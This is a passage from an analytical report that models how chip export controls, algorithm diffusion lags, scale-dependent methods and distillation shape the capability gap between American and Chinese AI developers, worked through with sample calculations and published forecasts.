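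A reasonable range for the delay before a restricted developer can use a secret method, if the method reaches it at all, is three to 15 months, with a central estimate of nine. Three months allows for a spy or recent hire who passes on a new idea almost immediately, plus the time needed to train a model. The nine- and 15-month figures come from the example of one well-informed hire a year. The 5.5 months based on Buck and Anders's estimate is in the lower half of the range, as expected from a comparison with such a well-connected outsider. The range is a judgement, and a secret that nobody leaks could last much longer than 15 months.

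| Diffusion lag for secret methods | Algorithmic gap at g = 3 | Algorithmic gap at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 15 months | 3.9 | 18 |

This range applies only to the part of progress that leaders keep secret. If half of each year's progress becomes public and takes eight months to spread, and the other half stays secret and takes nine, the average lag is 8.5 months. If the secret half takes three months instead, the average lag is 5.5 months and the algorithmic gap at g = 3 is 1.7; if it takes 15 months, the average lag is 11.5 months and the gap is 2.9.

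## Judging what a restricted developer can do with what it learns

A restricted developer with a working copy of a method doesn't always benefit from it as much as the leader does, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and others take experiments, engineering skill or particular chips to use well. The estimates of the diffusion lag so far assume that both benefit equally once the restricted developer has a working copy.

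### Methods that save more at larger scale

An innovation is scale-dependent if its efficiency gain grows with the compute used. A good example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and fitted a scaling law to each:

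LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

L is the loss, C is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The table applies the two formulas.

| Training operations | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Extra compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer |
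|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.82 | 5.37 | 6 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 15 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.16 | 37 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 91 times |

Suppose a restricted developer has 10¹⁶ operations of compute and the leader has 10¹⁷, and both switch to the Transformer on the same day. The switch makes the restricted developer 15 times as efficient and the leader 37 times as efficient, so the leader's gain is 2.4 times as large. In general, if the old method has exponent a, the new one has exponent b and the compute gap is R, the leader's gain is R^(b/a − 1) times the restricted developer's.

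The restricted developer has nothing left to learn, and ten times as many chips would close the whole gap. The total gap is tenfold when measured in Transformer compute, but 24-fold when measured in LSTM compute. An analyst who used LSTM compute for both developers would divide 24 by the tenfold compute gap, conclude that the leader's algorithms were 2.4 times as efficient and, at g = 3, mistake that difference for a diffusion lag of almost ten months.

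The choice of baseline also affects estimates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, which means they activate only a few groups of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The second result follows from the assumption that a mixture of experts always doubles a Transformer's efficiency. An analyst should therefore measure both developers against the newest method they both know.

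### Wider access and a higher frontier

The same table shows the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. The access effect is that the restricted developer, with a Transformer and 10¹⁶ operations, reaches a loss of 4.70, which is better than the 4.78 the leader used to get from ten times as much compute. The performance effect is that the leader's own loss falls to 4.16. The difference in loss between the two developers grows slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54.

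The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But they also note that some abilities improve rapidly once a model passes a certain level of performance. If a new method takes only the leader past that level, no one else will have the ability until further progress makes it affordable for them.

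Scale-dependent methods increase the performance effect for the leader and reduce the access effect for everyone else, though a restricted developer still gains from them in absolute terms.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They removed individual improvements, such as newer ways of encoding word order, from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

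They then used their scaling laws to estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was typical for a notable model in 2023. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and following the Chinchilla scaling laws contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the total on a log scale.

The total is very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals ranging from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

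Other evidence suggests that scale plays a smaller role. Ho and colleagues let the exponents in their regression change over time and found that these changes contributed little. This is weak evidence because later models also used more compute, so a regression can't easily separate better methods from larger scale. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the measured progress, and notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

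The results suggest that a restricted developer gains less from learning new algorithms if its compute doesn't grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the study to compare two cases. When compute grew as it actually did, efficiency doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it doubled about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. A developer that learned every method immediately but never got more chips would have improved at about half the leader's pace.

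The effect should be smaller between American and Chinese developers today, since both use Transformers and their compute differs by a factor of about ten. Its size depends on how much more a recent method helps at ten times the scale. The improvements to Transformers between 2017 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tested raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, so the leader gains 1.1 times as much from them. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the Chinchilla correction gives a gain of about 18-fold at 10²⁴ operations and 46-fold at 10²⁵, a ratio of 2.6.

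The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues estimate it as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. Chinese developers already train at scales where the design helps, as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models show.

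Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. A model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from, and Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Forethought notes that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. DeepSeek's R1 was large enough to benefit in January 2025, but nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gain changes with scale above the minimum needed.

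### Methods that help small developers

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested whether models can improve without more compute. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. They scored each method by comparing how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss, and a score above 1 means the method saved compute.

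| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (marks the order of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| These two with FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (attention heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token relates to only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

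Sanderson and colleagues concluded that chip restrictions can't stop all progress, because the methods in the first three rows helped even in tiny models. They called multi-query attention and sparse attention compute-dependent because the scores for both rose with model size. But neither score reached 1, so the experiment doesn't show that these two methods save training compute at any scale. Multi-query attention is mainly useful for serving users, and sparse attention for very long texts.

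The methods that did help gave a smaller benefit in the larger model. If that pattern continued, a restricted developer would benefit more from them than the leader, but would lose some of that advantage as it gained chips. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped training after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps a full run would need, so they may partly have measured how quickly a model learns at the start. Gundlach and colleagues tested many more sizes and found that similar improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at each size.

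Forethought cites a study that also suggests a gain can shrink with scale. It found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when it is plentiful, because a developer with enough compute does best by training on everything. Some of Chinese developers' efficiency could come from such methods. Developers presumably look for methods that work at the scale they expect to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that leaders may have found so many scale-dependent methods because their compute was growing.

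### The compute needed to discover a method

Inventing a method can take far less compute than using it in a frontier model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, though its largest benefits came at far larger scale.

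Barnett asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible using no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and a similar share with only eight H100s. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

Compute requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A large Chinese developer has far more than that, so it could still run a typical experiment.

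The conclusion is also too strong because Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, leaving out failed experiments and later ones that check whether a method works at scale. The study also gives each innovation equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two. Barnett's results are therefore good evidence that a restricted developer can invent methods, but they provide little evidence of how many it can test or how well it can choose among them.

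### Why copying still takes experiments

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. This work includes testing ideas at different scales, generating training data and training models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public.

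| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Spending on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

If copying removed the need for experiments, the Chinese companies should spend a much larger share on final runs. MiniMax spends a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the models, typical chip prices and assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran. They also measured money instead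 of operations, and the two can differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Even so, the compute gap in experiments may be wider than the gap in finished models. By these figures, OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as each Chinese company on final runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The periods don't match exactly, and Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns. MiniMax and Z.ai are also much smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba, so these ratios don't describe China as a whole.

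A developer that copies methods still needs experiments, partly because the gains from different methods don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual improvements, they got a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. A developer can't tell from another company's paper how much a method will add to the methods it already uses.

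A fair test can also require the right settings, and a developer copying a good method could reject it after choosing poor ones. A later study found only a small difference between an older optimiser and the standard one for training Transformers when the settings were well chosen, although researchers had long believed the older one was much worse. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to use the older optimiser with larger batches of training text.

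Small tests are particularly misleading for scale-dependent methods. Suppose a method triples the leader's efficiency at 10²⁶ operations, and its gain changes with scale as quickly as the Transformer's did. It would then multiply efficiency by only 1.2 at 10²⁵ operations and halve it at 10²⁴. A restricted developer that tests ideas at 10²⁴ operations, and whose largest runs use 10²⁵, would probably drop the method. If a former employee of the leader told it that the method worked, it could ignore the bad test, but its largest runs would still be only 20% more efficient.

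Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped OpenAI pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer copying them saves money if it knows which ones fail, because otherwise it must pay for large tests or risk its main training run.

### Retraining, large jobs and particular chips

Epoch AI's illustrative figure of three months to train a new model with a copied method holds only if the developer has enough chips. With a tenth of those chips, the same run would take 30 months, so a restricted developer has to train with less compute and accept a smaller benefit from the method.

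Running a very large training job also takes skill. Pilz and colleagues note that dividing training among more chips tends to create bottlenecks that leave some chips waiting, and that access to a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Denain and Wu assumed that developers pre-training on the H800 get 15% to 35% of its peak speed. A developer at the bottom of that range gets less than half as much work from each chip as one at the top. Part of any difference from developers using the H100 comes from the hardware, since the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

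Some methods save computing time only on particular chips. A graphics processor has a small, very fast memory and a large, slower one. FlashAttention divides the calculation of attention into pieces that fit in the fast memory, so the chip spends less time moving data. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 without changing the number of steps needed. A developer using Huawei chips would have to adapt the code to those chips' memory. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, so some of their techniques may not carry over to Nvidia's.

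The table sorts examples by what a developer needs in addition to the knowledge.

| Method | What else the developer needs | What more chips would change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding, layer normalisation | Almost nothing | Little, and the gain may shrink |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Nothing | The gain grows with the size of the run |
| Mixture of experts | Enough memory and fast connections for a very large model | The gain probably grows |
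| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | A model that sometimes succeeds, and compute for many attempts | More training, with an unknown effect on efficiency |
| FlashAttention | Code written for its type of chip | Little, if the new chips are of the same type |
| ZeRO (divides a model's training data structures among chips) | A cluster to test it on, equivalent to about 50 H100s in the original research | Larger models become practical to train |

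### How unused knowledge changes the value of new chips

The simple identity treats the algorithmic gap as fixed when chips arrive. If the restricted developer already knows some of the methods behind that gap, it is better to split it again:

algorithmic gap = gap from unknown methods × gap from known methods that need more compute

Suppose the compute gap is tenfold and the algorithmic gap is threefold. A factor of 1.5 in the algorithmic gap comes from methods the restricted developer doesn't know, and a factor of 2 comes from methods it knows but has too little compute to benefit from. If it had as many chips as the leader, it would be behind by a factor of only 1.5, because the methods it knows would start to help. The identity wrongly predicts that it would still be behind by a factor of three.

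*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms are useless without the compute to match them. In this report's notation:

effective compute = min(A, C) × C

Suppose both developers have algorithms of quality A = 50, but the leader has 100 units of compute and the restricted developer has 10, with which it can only achieve a quality of 10. The leader's effective compute is 50 × 100 = 5,000 and the restricted developer's is 10 × 10 = 100. The gap is fiftyfold, and using the identity, we would attribute a factor of five to algorithms. Yet giving the restricted developer 90 more units of compute would close the gap.

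Real methods are less extreme. Measured examples suggest that a known method is worth between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much at ten times the compute, and the high values come from two unusually important changes. A factor of 1 to 2 is a reasonable guess for the combined effect of recent methods. The developer's own inventions could have the opposite effect. If they double its efficiency at its present scale but add only 20% at the leader's scale, new chips would close less of the gap than the identity predicts.

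Inexperience delays the benefit of extra chips. A developer that receives ten times as many chips initially gets only 4.3 times as much useful compute if it runs them at 15% of peak speed instead of its usual 35%. It can use the chips immediately to serve users and run small experiments. A much larger training run takes longer, because the developer must first find out which methods still work at the new scale, then spend several months on the run.

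The delay should be shorter if the restricted developer gains only a moderate amount of compute. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and new chips take the restricted developer from a tenth of it to two-fifths. The leader passed that scale about seven months earlier, so some of the know-how may already have spread. Matching the leader's current scale would be harder, because few people outside the leading companies have ever worked at it. Chinese developers also have long experience with Nvidia hardware, which would help them more with H200s than with Huawei chips of equal total computing power.

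OpenAI's recent history may show both the delay and the later gain, if gw is right that a backlog of research explains its jump in pre-training. A restricted developer with a similar backlog could show little improvement for months after getting more chips and then catch up quickly, so an estimate based on its first models would underestimate how much the chips helped.

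## Calculating how much of the gap new chips would close

Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of compute and a restricted developer has 10. A single shipment gives the restricted developer another 40 units, which cuts the compute gap from 10 times to 2 times. The starting ratio is Pilz and Khan's central estimate for the five largest developers in each country.

By Pilz and Khan's projections for the end of 2026, an average top-five Chinese developer would need about 555,000 more B300 equivalents to have half as much compute as its American counterpart. That is about 1.4 million H200s, or about 1.1 million B30As, since the Institute for Progress expected the B30A to deliver half the B300's performance at half the price. A shipment that large does not look imminent. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of the company's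 chips, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026).

How much of the gap a shipment closes also depends on the type of chip and what it is used for. The Institute for Progress's figure of 50% extra cost for H200s applies to training, and the example above counts compute usable for training. The institute estimated that H200s are nearly level with Blackwell chips for many of the workloads involved in serving users, so a shipment of H200s could close more of the gap in that work.

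### The calculation in six steps

The base case assumes g = 3, the low end of the range for frontier progress, and a diffusion lag of six months. The leader's physical compute grows fivefold a year, so frontier effective compute grows by a factor of G = 3 × 5 = 15 a year.

1. Find the compute gap before and after the shipment: 10 and 2.
2. Find the algorithmic gap, g^τ. With g = 3 and a lag of half a year, it is 1.73.
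3. Multiply the two to get the total gap, which is 17.3 before the shipment and 3.5 after it.
4. Take natural logarithms: 2.85 before and 1.24 after.
5. Divide the fall by the starting value. The shipment closes 1.61 / 2.85, or 56%, of the gap.
6. Divide each logarithm by ln 15 and multiply by 12 to convert it into months. The restricted developer goes from 12.6 months behind to 5.5.

If R₀ is the compute gap before the shipment and R₁ the gap after it, the whole calculation is:

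share closed = ln(R₀ / R₁) / (ln R₀ + τ ln g)

months behind = 12 × (ln R + τ ln g) / ln G

The table compares the base case to instant diffusion and to a much higher g. In the last row, G is 100 because physical compute still grows fivefold.

| g | Diffusion lag | Total gap before and after | Share closed | Months behind before | Months behind after | Months behind with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
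| 3 | None | 10 and 2 | 70% | 10.2 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 months | 17.3 and 3.5 | 56% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6 months | 44.7 and 8.9 | 42% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

The chips remove 7.1 months of lag in both of the first two rows. Faster diffusion shortens the part of the lag that chips can't remove, so those 7.1 months are a larger share of the total. The compute ratios and G are enough to calculate how many months a shipment would remove, but calculating how close the restricted developer would then be to the frontier also requires the diffusion lag.

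All the "after" figures describe the restricted developer once it has trained a model on the new chips, and are based on an assumed compute gap of 2 at that point.

### Why equal compute leaves a lag of only 2.4 months

A developer with six-month-old methods and as many chips as the leader has now would be only 2.4 months behind, rather than six, because it would be using those methods with more compute than the leader had six months ago. The leader's compute has grown by a factor of 2.2 since then, so the restricted developer's models would be better than the leader's were at the time.

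The capability lag is a weighted average of two lags. The first is the time since the leader had as much compute as the restricted developer has now, and the second is the diffusion lag. The weights are proportional to the logarithms of the growth rates, ln 5 for compute and ln 3 for algorithms, which gives 59% for compute and 41% for algorithms. If the two developers had equal compute, the first lag would be zero, and a six-month diffusion lag would produce a capability lag of 2.4 months.

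In the base case, the restricted developer has half the leader's compute after the shipment, as much as the leader had 5.2 months ago. Its methods are six months old. The weighted average of these two lags is 5.5 months.

This also explains why raising g to 20 barely changes the number of months left. A higher g gives more weight to the age of the methods, but after the shipment the two ages are nearly the same. But each month of lag represents a larger gap in effective compute when g is higher. The gap is 3.5-fold at g = 3, with a lag of 5.5 months, and ninefold at g = 20, with a lag of 5.7 months.

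### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row and leaves the rest of the base case alone.

| Change to the base case | Share closed | Months behind before | Months behind after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| Compute gap of 6, because the restricted developer has more | 52% | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Compute gap of 18, because the restricted developer has less | 61% | 15.2 | 5.9 |
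| Compute gap of 6, because the leader has less | 69% | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Compute gap of 18, because the leader has more | 47% | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Diffusion lag of 4 months | 60% | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Diffusion lag of 14 months | 45% | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| g of 10 | 47% | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| g of 27 | 41% | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Efficiency surplus of 4.5 from the developer's own inventions | 119% | 6.0 | 1.1 ahead |
| Efficiency surplus of 4.5 from distillation | 8–100% | 6.0 | 0 to 5.5 |
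| Known methods worth twice as much at ten times the compute | 59% | 15.7 | 6.4 |

Pilz and Khan's interval for the compute gap runs from 6 to 18, and its effect depends on which side of the ratio is uncertain. If the uncertainty is about how many chips the restricted developer has, the developer ends up 5.0 to 5.9 months behind. This range is narrow because the 40 new units far outnumber the developer's existing ones. If the uncertainty is about the leader, the range is 3.2 to 8.1 months. Pilz and Khan's American figures are better supported than their Chinese ones, so the narrower range is probably the better guide.

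Estimates of the diffusion lag for methods that became public range from four to 14 months. At g = 3, this range leaves the restricted developer 4.7 to 8.8 months behind. The lag matters more when algorithms improve faster. At g = 10, the developer is 4.5 to 10.4 months behind, a wider range than the one for the leader's compute.

In the earlier example where g rose from 3 to 27 three months ago, the algorithmic gap is 3.0. The shipment then closes 47% of the total gap instead of 41% and leaves the restricted developer about 5.5 months behind.

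#### An existing efficiency surplus

The base case predicts a lag of 12.6 months before the chips arrive, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models. Suppose the developer is actually six months behind, as in the earlier example, so the total gap is a factor of 3.9. If its methods are also six months old, something else must be making its compute 4.5 times as effective.

The developer may have inventions of its own that the leader hasn't copied. If they work just as well on a much larger cluster, the shipment would take the developer from six months behind to 1.1 months ahead.

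The surplus could instead come entirely from distillation, which stops helping at the frontier. The restricted developer would then end up between level with the leader and 5.5 months behind. If it ended up 5.5 months behind, the visible lag would have fallen by only half a month. The chips would have replaced distillation, because the developer would be getting from its own training what it used to get from American models. But an observer who saw only the small change in the lag might conclude that the chips had been almost useless.

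Anthropic thinks developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. If so, new chips could also make distillation more productive, up to the level of the best model available to imitate.

A mix of distillation and the developer's own inventions is more likely than either alone. If distillation contributes a factor of 3 and the developer's inventions contribute a factor of 1.5, the developer will still be 3.7 months behind after the shipment once distillation stops helping.

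Whether distillation remains possible therefore changes how much of the gap the chips appear to close. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If such safeguards worked completely and the surplus had come only from distillation, the restricted developer would fall to 12.6 months behind, and the same shipment would then visibly shorten the gap by 7.1 months.

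#### Methods that need scale

The last row of the table adds methods that the restricted developer already knows but can't fully exploit. In this row, they are worth twice as much to the leader as to the restricted developer, which is the top of the range suggested by the evidence on scale-dependent innovations. Including them brings the total gap before the shipment to 34.6.

That extra factor shrinks when the chips arrive. If the benefit follows a power law, a factor of 2 at a tenfold compute gap becomes 1.23 at a twofold gap, and the restricted developer ends up 6.4 months behind. An analyst who treated the whole algorithmic gap as fixed would predict 8.6 months and underestimate the chips' effect by more than two months.

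#### The input that matters most

The result depends most on the source of the efficiency surplus, which can change it by 6.6 months, from 1.1 months ahead to 5.5 months behind, even if the observed lag before the shipment stays the same. At g = 3, the leader's compute has the second-largest effect, with a range of 4.9 months, followed by the diffusion lag, with 4.1 months. At g = 10, the diffusion lag has a larger effect than the leader's compute.

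The most important input in this ranking also has the least direct evidence. More precise chip counts would help, but they wouldn't show whether a restricted developer would stay as efficient at the frontier.

### What published forecasts assume about diffusion

An analyst can also run the same formulas backwards, using a forecast of the capability lag and a compute gap to solve for the diffusion lag that would make the two consistent.

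Anthropic wrote in May that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. It cited an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At G = 15 and g = 3, a 12-month lead requires a diffusion lag of 3.4 months, and a 24-month lead requires 33 months. At g = 10, the required lags are eight and 28 months.

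The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore easy to reach if methods keep spreading about as fast as they seem to now. Reaching the upper end would require either much slower diffusion or a much larger compute gap. With a six-month diffusion lag and g = 3, the compute gap would have to be about 130-fold. Anthropic expects the gap to widen, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But even with a fiftyfold gap in total compute, reaching the upper end would require a diffusion lag of 16 months.

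Two things could make the upper end easier to reach. First, more compute may also speed up algorithmic research, as Anthropic claims, which would widen the algorithmic gap even if ideas spread as quickly as before. Barnett's results give some reason to doubt that claim. Second, Anthropic may be defining the lead as the time China will take to catch up to a given American model, since it imagines China matching American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If Chinese effective compute grew only tenfold a year, a 24-month wait would correspond to a hundredfold gap, and the implied diffusion lag would fall from 33 months to 24.

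In Anthropic's other scenario, where the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it benefits if readers see a large difference between the two scenarios.

#### Rhodium Group's compute scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, forecasts compute ratios instead of months. In its scenario with looser controls, Chinese companies could rent American compute through large US cloud providers. In the scenario with tighter controls, the US would enforce its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraw licences for H200 exports. In both scenarios, the result in 2030 depends on how well China expands its own chip production.

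Ratios alone include no assumption about how quickly algorithms spread, so the table uses an assumed lag of six months, with g = 3, G = 15 and no efficiency surplus.

| Scenario | Year | US compute divided by Chinese | Implied lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 2027 | 7 | 11.1 |
| Looser controls, weak Chinese production | 2030 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Looser controls, strong Chinese production | 2030 | 3 | 7.3 |
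| Tighter controls | 2027 | 12 | 13.4 |
| Tighter controls, weak Chinese production | 2030 | 17 | 15.0 |
| Tighter controls, strong Chinese production | 2030 | 5 | 9.6 |

Tighter controls double the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x, which adds 3.1 months. A different diffusion lag would shift every row of the table by the same amount, so this increase stays the same as long as the lag doesn't vary between policies. The ratios compare countries, so the months in the table don't describe the gap between any particular pair of companies.

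Rhodium Group sells neither models nor chips, but it does argue that any coherent policy must first stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. It also identifies a disagreement relevant to g. Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls think AI systems that build their successors could give the frontrunner a decisive lead, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees them as another step in ordinary development. If Anthropic is right, the gap in effective compute could soon be very large even if the diffusion lag is short.

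#### The nine-month lag and Moonshot's releases

Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* traces the nine-month lag that Ahmed reported in November to internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, a month before the new rule on overseas data centres. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could grow from between three and six months to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely, so the figure was not originally a forecast about the new chip rules.

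The estimate is therefore more useful for measuring distillation than diffusion. If nothing else changed, an extra three months at G = 15 means distillation had made DeepSeek's compute about twice as effective, and an extra six months almost four times as effective. This agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. DeepSeek's researchers know their own training data, and they weren't addressing the public. But their estimate reached readers second-hand, and engineers who rely on American models could overestimate how much they would lose without them.

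A compute gap of 10 with a nine-month lag gives an algorithmic gap of 0.76, so DeepSeek's researchers would be assuming that Chinese developers were more efficient than American ones even without distillation. A smaller compute gap would avoid this assumption. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between individual laboratories, the algorithmic gap is 2.2 and the diffusion lag is 8.5 months.

Dan Wang's judgement in Freedom Frequency has a similar implication. He combined a lead of six to nine months with a national compute gap of about sevenfold. A nine-month lead would require almost instant diffusion, and a six-month lead would require Chinese developers to have a surplus of 1.8.

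| Forecast or judgement | Compute gap | Implied algorithmic gap | Implied diffusion lag at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12-month lead | 11 | 1.4 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic, 24-month lead | 11 | 20 | 33 months |
| Wang, six-month lead | 7 | 0.55 | None, and a surplus of 1.8 |
| Wang, nine-month lead | 7 | 1.1 | 0.9 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, nine-month lag without distillation | 10 (assumed) | 0.76 | None, and a surplus of 1.3 |

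People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Parekh writes that data centres outside China provided the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips. If Moonshot lost 80% of its compute, repeating the same training run would take five times as long. It must therefore be expecting to find other chips, train smaller models or use better methods. Moonshot also has a reason to stress the damage, because it would like the rule relaxed.

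The forecast shows that the diffusion lag depends partly on chips, though it doesn't estimate how quickly ideas reach Moonshot. An idea that arrives at a random moment waits three months on average for the next model if releases come every six months, and six months if they come once a year. By slowing releases, losing the chips could therefore add three months to the diffusion lag even if Moonshot's engineers learned of new methods just as quickly.

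New chips could instead shorten the restricted developer's diffusion lag by letting it train models more often. If the 40 extra units in the base case cut the lag from six months to three, the developer would end up 4.3 months behind rather than 5.5.

### Four errors and how each one shows

An analyst can check the calculation by using it to estimate the lag that exists before the new chips arrive, then comparing the result with the lag observed in actual models. If the two disagree, at least one input is wrong or missing. This check can reveal some of the following errors, but the analyst has to look for the others separately.

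- **Counting distillation as algorithmic skill.** The sign is an algorithmic gap below 1, followed by a prediction that new chips will carry the restricted developer past the leader. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that distillation could undercut chip controls because Chinese developers can build on their rivals' capabilities. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest separating homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States. For this calculation the second group needs dividing again: smuggled chips belong in the compute gap, espionage and returning researchers shorten the diffusion lag, and distillation needs a factor of its own.

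- **Using a catch-up rate for the leader's private lead.** Here the restricted developer seems far behind even with equal chips. Suppose an analyst puts g = 20 into the base case but leaves G at 15. With equal compute and six-month-old methods, the developer comes out 6.6 months behind. That can't be right, because it would make the developer worse than the leader was six months ago, when the leader had the same methods and fewer chips. A g larger than G also implies that the leader's physical compute is shrinking.

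- **Mixing national and single-developer compute.** The calculated lag before the shipment then fails to match the one the analyst started with. A six-month lag and Parrack's laboratory ratio of 3.5 give an algorithmic gap of 1.1. Combining that with his national ratio of nine produces a lag of 10.2 months. Comparing one large company with small ones causes the same trouble. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, a ratio that describes neither the two countries nor their largest developers.

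- **Treating shared progress as closing a compute gap.** In this case the gap shrinks although nobody has received any chips. If both developers adopt a method that makes training four times as efficient, an analyst who credits only the restricted developer will put the total gap at 2.5 instead of 10 and predict that five times as many chips would give it twice the leader's effective compute. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 could invite this mistake. The company says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match others with two to three trillion. Even if that is true, the design narrows the gap only for as long as the leaders have nothing as good.
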